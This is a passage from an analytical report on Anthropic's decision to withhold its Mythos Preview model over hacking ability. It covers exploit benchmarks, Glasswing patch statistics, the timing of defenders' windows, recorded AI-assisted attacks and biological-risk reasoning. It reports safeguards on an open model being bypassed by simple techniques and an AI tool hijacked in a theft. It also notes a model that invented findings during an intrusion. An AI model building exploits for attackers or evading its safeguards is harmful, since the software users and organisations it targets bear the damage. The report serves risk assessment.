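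At a reader's suggestion, AISLE also gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code. Only one recognised in all three runs that the code was now safe, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that reports a flaw in both the original and the corrected code has not really found it. Stanislav Fort answers that a well-designed system around the model can filter out such errors, and that this system matters more than the model. But AISLE had also done part of the search itself by picking out the relevant code, whereas Anthropic had Mythos search whole programs.

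David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, set a harder task than AISLE's by supplying whole files. They gave three other models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of its 18 attempts, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw when AISLE gave it only the relevant function, which suggests that AISLE's preparation had helped it a lot.

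This experiment probably understates what other models could do. The identifier listed for Opus 4.7 appears to belong to Opus 4, a model from May 2025. Each stage of a search also had a 15-minute limit. David and Gervais didn't run Mythos under the same conditions, so we can't tell from their results how much better it would have done.

Better tools can make up for some of the difference between models. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that Niels Provos reproduced findings like those of Mythos with Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. He used a harness, software that lets a model run code, read files and remember earlier work. Reproducing a published finding is easier than discovering it, because the researcher knows there is something to find. But the result supports the sceptics' more moderate claim that people could have found many of these flaws with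 models that were already available.

### The effect of spending

Anthropic's partners disclosed far more flaws after they got Mythos, but Epoch AI points out that the programme came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which produced several dozen findings, cost less than $20,000, so the full amount could pay for at least 5,000 such searches. If the partners had spent as much on an older model, they might also have found many more flaws.

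Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms, described earlier, does not remove this problem. The programme gave its members both the model and money to run it, and the comparison firms got neither from Anthropic. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of joining the programme, which is useful for judging the policy but does not isolate the model's ability.

Measuring that ability would require giving Mythos and an older model the same budget on the same code. Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points comes close, because it gave each model the same number of runs. But AISLE notes that Mythos cost several times as much to use as Opus 4.6. If each Mythos run cost more than about 2.3 times as much as an Opus 4.6 run, Opus 4.6 found more minor crashes per dollar. This might not hold at larger budgets, because repeated runs of Opus 4.6 would increasingly find the same crashes.

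Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Mythos can often test a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it, which saves reviewers time. The curl results give some reason to doubt even these advantages, though Stenberg said the ordinary bugs in the May report included hardly any false positives.

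### Being ahead and being dangerous

The claim about building exploits held up, but only a weaker version of the claim about finding flaws did. Mythos was very good at finding flaws, though nobody has shown that it was much better than earlier models for the same money.

Exploits mattered more to the decision to withhold. An attacker with a model that builds exploits can start from flaws that vendors have already announced, which is the situation ExploitBench tests. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that this ability had concerned Anthropic most in its internal testing. An auditor should look for a document from before 7 April that gives the same reason.

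Even so, ranking Mythos against other models does not show how much damage it could do. Critics who compared it with GPT-5.5 tended to treat its rank and its danger as the same question. If the two models had been equally capable, Mythos might have been less dangerous than Anthropic feared, or OpenAI might have released something more dangerous than people realised. AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

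There is substantial but incomplete evidence that Mythos was dangerous in absolute terms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. Its simulations had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so they don't show whether it could break into a well-defended organisation. The ExploitBench results are more worrying in this respect because the benchmark kept one of V8's main protections on. Together, these results make a serious rise in attacks plausible, but they fall well short of showing that Mythos could break into almost anything.

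In the expected-cost test set out earlier, a model's absolute ability affects the chance (p) and size (H) of the harm, while its lead over rivals affects the share of that harm that withholding can prevent (r).

Mythos's lead shrank over the summer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI later scored Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3, at 32% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2 but far below Mythos.

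*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, the harder test. Its developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills.

This reduced what Anthropic could prevent by withholding Mythos, though it didn't make the model any less dangerous than it had been in April. Anthropic expected this, predicting in May that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within six to twelve months. The exploit tests therefore support a temporary restriction much better than an indefinite one.

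## Whether the delay gave defenders useful time

The value of temporarily restricting Mythos Preview depends partly on what defenders did in the meantime. Finding a flaw helps only if someone writes a patch and the people who run the software install it. For early access to give defenders an advantage, all of this has to happen before attackers find a substitute for the model and before its public release.

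A patch can increase the risk of attack while few people have installed it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. This matters especially for Mythos, whose clearest strength was turning known flaws into working exploits.

### The chance that protection comes first

Commey expresses this condition as a formula. Suppose selected defenders finish deploying protection at a constant rate μ, so that they take 1/μ years on average, and sophisticated attackers find a substitute at rate λS. If the public release comes after τ years, the chance that protection is in place before both events is

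μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if neither faced a deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

Commey's illustrative rates are μ = 2.5 a year, or just under five months to deploy protection, and λS = 0.95, as before. The table compares the result with two more favourable cases.

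| Length of window | Commey's rates | If attackers never find a substitute | If defenders deploy twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 32% | 34% | 53% |
| 4 months | 50% | 57% | 72% |
| 1 year | 70% | 92% | 84% |

At these rates, a two-month window succeeds about a third of the time and a four-month window about half the time. Stopping attackers from ever finding a substitute would add only two percentage points to the two-month success rate, while doubling the speed of deployment would add 21. An auditor of a short window should therefore put more effort into measuring how fast defenders patched than into dating the arrival of rival models.

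A long window can still be nearly useless. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers take three months (λS = 4). A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer window would not do noticeably better.

The formula treats protection as a single event. It leaves out patches that don't work, uneven installation and leaks from the selected defenders. For a programme that deals with thousands of flaws, the result is more useful when read as the share that defenders fix in time.

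### When the Mythos window closed

Commey's public release gives everyone the model's weights. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June gave much less access, because the model was hosted and had classifiers. Later models kept similar blocks, and Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models still had safeguards that "block most cyber work". The defenders in Project Glasswing therefore kept much of their advantage after June.

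August, when GLM-5.3 appeared, is a more natural end point. The original partners then had roughly four months from the announcement on 7 April. Under the outcome standard, an auditor can use the August date instead of a guessed rate for attackers, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 57% at Commey's deployment rate. However, a state could have had a secret substitute sooner.

Other members had less time, because Anthropic announced the expansion to about 150 more organisations at the start of June, a week before Fable 5 came out. Some defenders outside Glasswing also had a strong tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced a version of GPT-5.5 for security research in May, so some of the fixes made during the window might have happened without Mythos.

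### What the partners found and fixed

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Most had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

Mozilla's experience is better evidence of protection, because Mozilla fixed the vulnerabilities it found. While testing Mythos, it found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox updates itself by default, so these fixes probably reached most users well before August.

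Open-source projects were much slower. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of them itself and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain them, who had patched 75 (14%). After this update, Schneier complained that "almost none" of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy".

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some patches came out without an announcement, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also caused part of the delay, because it had not yet reported another 827 flaws that it had confirmed and considered serious.

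The company also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would make it too low. The 14% is a better guide to maintainers' speed. If Anthropic sent the 530 reports at a steady pace over the previous 45 to 60 days, the patching rate for each flaw was about 1.9 to 2.5 a year, which means a flaw took five to six months to patch on average. This is close to Commey's assumed rate, but it doesn't include the time users then took to install the patch.

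Companies seem to patch vulnerabilities much faster when they own the code. Anthropic reported that companies using a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7 had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributed this largely to the companies fixing their own code. Since Opus 4.7 was publicly available, defenders could apparently do much of this work without the model Anthropic was withholding.

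The totals later grew much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found through Glasswing between April and July. Anthropic's open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had been rated serious.

The number of serious flaws roughly tripled between May and October. The totals of 10,000 and 129,000 are not directly comparable, because the May figure counted only serious flaws from the first weeks of the programme, while the October figure covers four months and includes flaws of every severity.

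Anthropic based the October count on a survey that only some partners answered, and it expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher". That estimate depends on how much the other partners found, and partners with little to report may have been less likely to reply. An auditor would also want to know how each partner verified the flaws it reported.

The 129,000 figure also counts all flaws found, whether or not anyone had fixed them. Two days after publishing it, Anthropic (2026), which had reason to present the programme as a success, acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

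### The dispute over open-source fixes

The most detailed criticism comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities. It benefits commercially from being seen as an authority on the subject, but it took most of its figures from Anthropic's own records. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. He had also traced 442 public vulnerability records (CVEs) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026.

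Garrity said the gap between findings and fixes looked like "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by publication.

Anthropic's 129,000 and VulnCheck's 217 could both be accurate, because they describe different software at different stages of repair.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
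|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 (May) | Serious flaws in partners' own software | Partners' reports to Anthropic |
| At least 129,000 (October) | Verified flaws of all severities, found from April to July | Anthropic's survey of some partners |
| 37,966 (November) | Possible flaws in open-source software, most of them unreviewed | Anthropic's dashboard of running totals |
| 217 (November) | Open-source flaws marked as fixed | Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual flaws |
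| 442 (November) | CVEs credited to Anthropic | VulnCheck's own search |

Dividing 217 by 37,966 makes the programme look worse than it was, because maintainers were unlikely to fix flaws that nobody had reported to them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009.

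The figure of 217 is also too low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects from Anthropic's disclosure programme, with 629 confirmed as patched. Anthropic's records had been inconsistent before, when the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger listed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

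VulnCheck claims that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months, but that figure covers only Anthropic's ledger. The company's other count rose by 208. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, so its dates don't reliably show when maintainers fixed anything. VulnCheck's own 442 records also suggest that the ledger is incomplete.

Even the higher number of fixes is low. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities and knew of 97 fixes, or 6%. By November, the known share of fixes had risen to 12%. If the reports went out at a roughly steady pace over seven months, 12% implies a patching rate of about 0.5 a year. At that rate, Commey's formula gives a four-month window a 13% chance of success.

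This estimate is probably too pessimistic for serious flaws, which maintainers had been patching faster in May. Many of the reports also went out without a human check, at the maintainers' request, and some of those may not describe real vulnerabilities. But the estimate leaves out the time users take to install a patch.

Maintainers may have had good reason to put some reports aside. Garrity compared severity ratings for ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude called 91.5% of them serious, and the maintainers 51.3%.

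Anthropic was meanwhile finding possible flaws much faster than it could report them. Between May and November it found almost 15,000 more candidates and sent maintainers about 3,500 more reports. In June, VulnCheck estimated that clearing the backlog at the early pace would take about 2.4 years. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that the bottleneck was its human capacity to validate findings. More months of exclusive access to Mythos would not have removed that bottleneck, although more reviewers might have.

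VulnCheck also found it odd that Anthropic's true-positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that prove valid, had risen from 91.4% to 94.2% while duplicates accumulated. Duplicates don't lower the rate, because Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as valid. But in the figures EconoTimes published, the number of findings confirmed as valid rose by 1,433 from August to November, while the number reviewed rose by only 1,368. Anthropic must have reclassified at least 65 older findings or changed how it counts, and an auditor should ask which.

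### What the duplicates suggest

VulnCheck warned in September that the longer Anthropic held on to findings, the more likely other people were to find the same flaws first. In November, Anthropic's ledger listed 1,654 duplicates, up from two in the previous version, and VulnCheck took the increase as confirmation. It put duplicates at 4.4% of all findings, but most findings had never reached the ledger. Of the 7,349 that had, 23% were duplicates.

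The jump is weak evidence of a trend. EconoTimes pointed out that the two earlier entries were labeled "merged", so the categories are not directly comparable. Some duplicates may also be flaws that Anthropic's own scans reported twice. An auditor would need to know who first found each flaw, and when.

There is better evidence that other people were finding the same flaws. By September, Garrity had identified 18 that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery". It gave no figure, but it cut the time before it publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. It did so despite recognising that this might put more pressure on maintainers, so it presumably takes the problem seriously.

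Rediscovery has mixed implications for the decision to withhold Mythos. A defender-first window works only if defenders fix the flaws that attackers would later have found. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders fix 100, and attackers then look for 100. If both sides search at random, defenders will have fixed only about ten of the flaws that attackers would have found. If both sides tend to find the same 200 easy flaws, defenders will have fixed about 50 of them. Some overlap between searches therefore helps Glasswing.

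But if people without Mythos were finding these flaws, withholding the model did less to keep the flaws from attackers. Defenders would also have fixed some of them without the programme. A high rate of rediscovery therefore strengthens the case for fixing flaws quickly, but weakens the claim that Anthropic had to restrict Mythos to make quick fixes possible. It is less relevant to Mythos's ability to build exploits, where the model's lead was clearer.

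Rediscovery also makes a slow programme more dangerous. If outsiders find 3% of the known flaws each month, they will have found about 17% of those left unpatched for six months. In mid-November, some serious flaws that Anthropic had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Maintainers may have fixed some of these, but the first 90 days had not protected anyone from any that remained unfixed.

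### Amodei's defence of the delay

In October 2026 Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Constantin, Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine decisions he described as commercially costly but good for safety. He said stronger safeguards were in place by June, when Anthropic made Mythos-class models generally available.

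Anthropic lost part of a several-month lead, which is some evidence that it was sincere but not that the delay protected anyone, since a developer can give up its lead while its partners leave their software unpatched. Partners started only some weeks before the April announcement, so counting from February, as Amodei does, overstates how long defenders had.

Amodei's mention of safeguards is a better argument for the delay. In May, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos that could cause severe harm. If that was true, and adequate classifiers could not have been ready much before June, the delay could have been justified even if Glasswing had fixed nothing.

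The evidence that defenders used the time well is mixed. Organisations such as Mozilla, which control their own code and can update their users' software, probably gained a useful head start. Many open-source projects mainly ended up with a longer list of reports. Anthropic hoped to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders" when it expanded the programme in June, but its published figures do not come close to showing one.

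The most important missing figure is the share of serious flaws found through Glasswing that had been fixed on most affected systems by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic does not appear to have published it. Large software companies can often see which versions their customers run, so an auditor could estimate the share from a random sample of the flaws. A sample of 400 would give it to within about five percentage points.

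If the share of flaws fixed was well over half, giving defenders a head start worked roughly as intended, though some of those fixes might have happened without Mythos. If it was closer to the 12% to 14% of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched, Amodei's defence would depend almost entirely on the safeguards.

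## Attacks recorded after comparable models became available

Attackers' behavior after other developers released comparable models is the best available proxy for what they would have done with Mythos Preview. Some critics argue that Anthropic had nothing to fear because no catastrophe followed the release of such models. The strength of that argument depends largely on which release they mean.

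### When comparable models arrived

The table uses ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for Chrome, as a rough guide to how close each model came. The scores come from different testers, and GLM-5.3's comes from its own developer.

| Model | Available from (2026) | Access | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Selected organisations only | 57.2 |
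| GPT-5.5 | April | Hosted, with limits on dangerous hacking requests | 40.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June, with a suspension until 1 July | Hosted, with hacking requests sent to a weaker model | Not comparable |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Open weights | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open weights | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Announced 14 August, weights due two weeks later | Open weights | 54.4 |

Only GLM-5.3 gave the public exploit capabilities close to Mythos Preview's without effective safeguards, as Anthropic said on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

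Anthropic has an interest in making a competitor's open model look reckless. But in the statement the company also concedes that the head start was over within about five months, which limits what it can claim for its own restriction. The US government's CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour version of ExploitGym, which covers a wider range of software. Mythos Preview had completed 157 with only two hours for each flaw. If the two set-ups were otherwise alike, GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos Preview on ordinary software than on Chrome. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 completed 247 in the six-hour version, so the best restricted model was well ahead again by August.

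The security firm Irregular ran a test closer to a real break-in. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models did better.

### How far open weights trail

The usual estimate of the delay before an open-weight equivalent appears is four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July.

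The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has less confidence in the network result because it tested fewer networks, and because a model may get stuck there due to poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

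On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more than twice as many attempts with the open model, which narrows the gap a little further.

AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict when open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimate still held. GLM-5.3's weights were due on 28 August, and four to seven months from the Mythos announcement runs from early August to early November. Anthropic had predicted a wait of six to twelve months only about three months before the 28 August date.

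### Google's counts of exploited flaws

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, publishes one of the main records of attacks on software flaws. The group combines its own investigations with outside reports it considers reliable. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, it concluded that AI was "measurably changing" how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover.

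That finding is evidence that something has changed, but it is much weaker evidence about Mythos. Any of the year's models could have changed the overall pace, and defenders are responsible for some of the faster discovery. The report also came out only about a month after GLM-5.3's weights were due, so it can hardly reflect much of that model's effect.

Google's annual count of zero-days shows how large an effect would have to be to be noticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. The group tracked 90 in 2025, down from an earlier record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

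At a rate of 90 zero-days a year, about 30 would occur in four months. If they occur independently, that count would often vary between 19 and 41 by chance, so a model that raised zero-day attacks by a quarter would probably go unnoticed for at least four months. Google also warns that it may not know of every case and that its numbers can change as investigators discover old incidents.

The definition of a zero-day excludes attacks on flaws for which the vendor has already published a patch. These attacks are more important because Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in turning known flaws into working exploits. They could double while the count of zero-days stayed level.

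### The criminal exploit of May 2026

In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group had written it to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the group planned to use it on a mass scale but had made errors that probably interfered with that plan. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch.

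Google did not believe the criminals had used its model, Gemini, according to a Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. So investigators may be able to tell that an AI model wrote an exploit without learning which one.

The case offers evidence both for and against withholding Mythos Preview. The group evidently did not need the model to build a zero-day exploit, which lowers the marginal risk of releasing it. But the case shows that criminals were trying to use AI for mass attacks in the spring of 2026 and were held back partly by mistakes that a better model might have helped them avoid.

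Practitioners described a similar situation in June. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), one researcher said that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs in circulation "just aren't that good right now". He thought attackers wanted to use AI at scale but mostly lacked the skill. If skill was the main obstacle, a model that could build exploits with little guidance would have helped those attackers far more than one that needed expert handling. Anthropic's claim that engineers with no security training got a working exploit overnight therefore matters more here than its model's test scores.

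### Two exploited flaws out of 442

In a more direct test, VulnCheck compared the 442 public vulnerability records credited to Anthropic with its own list of flaws known to have been exploited. As of 9 November, two of the 442 (0.45%) were on the list. VulnCheck presented this result under the heading "The Danger Narrative Isn't Adding Up".

The figure is some evidence that attackers found few of these flaws worth using. VulnCheck could strengthen this evidence by calculating the same percentage for flaws of similar age and severity that other researchers found. A clearly lower figure for Anthropic would suggest that its findings were less useful to attackers than their severity ratings implied.

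The percentage is a nearly useless measure of what an attacker with Mythos could have done, though. The flaws on the list are the ones that Anthropic reported to the people who could fix them. An attacker would have kept them secret and used them before anyone wrote a patch. One would also expect a low rate of exploitation if early disclosure worked.

The list also omits most of Anthropic's findings, because about four-fifths of the possible flaws it had found in open-source software were still not public in November. If an attacker had independently discovered one of those flaws, outsiders could not have connected the attack with Anthropic's findings.

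VulnCheck's percentage also gives every flaw the same weight, so it doesn't measure how many victims each exploit reaches, which is what matters. If criminals had exploited five more of the 442 flaws, and used each to break into a thousand companies, the share exploited would have risen from 0.45% to 1.6%, which would still look low.

VulnCheck's method identifies who found a flaw, not which tool an attacker used to exploit it. Someone who exploited one of the two flaws may have used GPT-5.5, GLM-5.3 or no AI model.

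### What developers see on their own services

Developers can more easily connect an attack with a model because they keep records of their customers' requests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November, it reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had directed Claude Code at about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented findings, such as login details that did not work.

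Both cases came months before Mythos Preview. They show that capable attackers were willing to hand much of an operation to an AI model, even one hosted by an American company that could read their requests. That supports Anthropic's fear of what such attackers would do with a better model. The small number of successful break-ins in the second case also suggests that the weaker model limited them considerably.

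Google's May 2026 report is also partly a developer's misuse report. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the report described malware that used Gemini while running, and state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia that used AI to research vulnerabilities. OpenAI's reports, cited earlier on propaganda, also rely on a developer's access to its customers' activity.

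These reports have two weaknesses. Developers choose which cases to publish, and each case is publicity for their monitoring. They also know only about the misuse they caught. OpenAI could trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own research model because the model was running on OpenAI's systems.

Open weights make the second weakness worse. Criminals used to buy stolen access to hosted models, or prompts that got around the models' safeguards. An analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals could now download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves. A criminal who switches no longer appears in the developer's logs, so reported misuse might fall after June only because abusers had moved to models that nobody monitors.

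### "A comparable model came out and no catastrophe followed"

In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold Mythos set and that its weights had been public for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but an acceleration rather than a "step change in risk".

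Lambert uses GLM-5.3, which avoids the weakness of the earlier comparison with GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 is close enough to Mythos that a long period with few or no recorded attacks after its release would be real evidence, at least about attacks on software like Chrome.

Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to let defenders scan their own code while blocking dangerous uses, so a lack of disasters after June may mean only that the safeguards worked. The same is true of GPT-5.5. This is less of a problem for GLM-5.3, whose safeguards were so easy to bypass that they explain little of the lack of disasters.

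The weakest part of the argument is the short observation period. If publishing such a model caused an average of one catastrophic attack a year, there would still be a 92% chance of none in the first month. At four a year, the chance would be 72%. An observer would need about nine months without an attack, until late May 2027, to reject a rate of four a year at the usual 5% level, and three years to reject a rate of one a year.

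These figures favor Lambert's argument too much because they assume that attackers can begin on the day of release. A criminal group needs time to set up the model, find targets and get in, and victims often discover a break-in months later. Governments also expected a delay. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

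Defences had also improved between April and August. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, large companies had searched their own products for flaws, and security teams had read months of warnings. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September therefore faced better-protected targets than someone with Mythos would have faced in April. Anthropic can reasonably say that its restriction partly explains the low level of recorded attacks.

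Most of the open-source flaws that Glasswing reported were still unpatched in November, so if attackers with GLM-5.3 left that software alone too, patches cannot fully explain the lack of attacks. The best use of the GLM-5.3 release would be to compare attacks on software that Glasswing had largely fixed with attacks on similar software that it had not. A rise in attacks only on the unfixed software would support Anthropic's account, and no rise in either group would support Lambert's.

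Some of the improvement in defence would also have happened under open release. Defenders can download GLM-5.3 as easily as attackers can, and Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. Lambert has since said that his view was closer to the idea that open models balance attack and defence. With an open release in April, however, defenders would have received the model on the same day as attackers and without the warning, and patches take longer to deploy than exploits take to build.

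### The wave of flaws in October

Soon after Lambert published his argument, a series of critical flaws became public, including two in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it. He thought that the word "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

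The events of October are weaker evidence against him than they seem. Publishing a flaw is not an attack. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) that researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, so the flaws were not discovered with GLM-5.3. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

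Hackers also stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools in the process. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the other steps needed no AI. Lambert himself noted that the industry's long history of thefts makes a new effect hard to detect there.

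Lambert describes a more worrying test by Epoch AI. Its staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, even if the user clicked on nothing. Lambert pointed out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, and that the exploit is only one stage of an attack. These points are a fair reply to predictions of immediate collapse, but they are less reassuring about ordinary crime, because criminals are already good at luring people to websites.

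Counts of exploits would leave out some of the damage. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argued in the summer that open models had already given attackers much of what they needed, including the ability to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. If he is right, withholding Mythos did nothing about a large part of AI-assisted crime, and anyone studying the effects of open models should examine fraud losses as well as software flaws.

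The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 became available count against the most dramatic forecasts. Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. If he meant that major systems would fail within weeks, that now looks unlikely, even allowing for better defences, because a closely matched model became available to everyone without that happening. The record is also consistent with a slower rise in break-ins that costs billions of dollars over a year or two, and harm on that scale could have justified a two-month delay.

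## Biological capabilities, where harm is too rare to count

Hackers attack companies every day, so even an incomplete count of their attacks is useful to an auditor. In biology, developers mainly fear that a model will help someone start an epidemic, and no model is known to have done so.

A shortcut called the rule of three shows how little a blank record proves. If attacks happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is exp(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n quiet years, an auditor can therefore rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, only rates above about

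3/n a year

Three years without an attack are compatible with an average of one attack a year. Anthropic switched on its first strong bioweapons safeguards in May 2025, and the period without an attack since then is compatible with an average of almost two a year. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% would take about 300 years without an attack.

An attack would not settle the question either. After one attack in three years, the 95% range for the underlying rate would run from about one every 120 years to almost two a year, and the auditor would still have to show that the attacker had needed the model. Because auditors cannot apply the outcome standard to biology within a useful time, they have to rely on evidence about the steps before an attack, above all on how much models help people who could not otherwise do the work.

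### What developers held back

Four decisions from 2025 show how developers acted on this kind of uncertainty.

| Decision | What the developer held back | What it knew | What it could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May) | Answers to a narrow set of weapons-related requests | The model did better on biology tests than its predecessors | That it could substantially help people with basic technical training |
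| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (July and August) | Similar answers | It had no definitive evidence that a novice could cause severe harm with them | That a novice could |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (July to August) | The open weights, for a few weeks | Even after hostile retraining, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's danger threshold | That someone would later retrain it more effectively |
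| Arc Institute, Evo 2 (February) | Training data on viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | The model performed poorly on those viruses | That users would put the data back |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company launched Opus 4 with the safeguards for Level 3 of its scaling policy before it had determined whether the model needed them. The previous model had not required them. Launching with the safeguards gave Anthropic time to refine them, and the company might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

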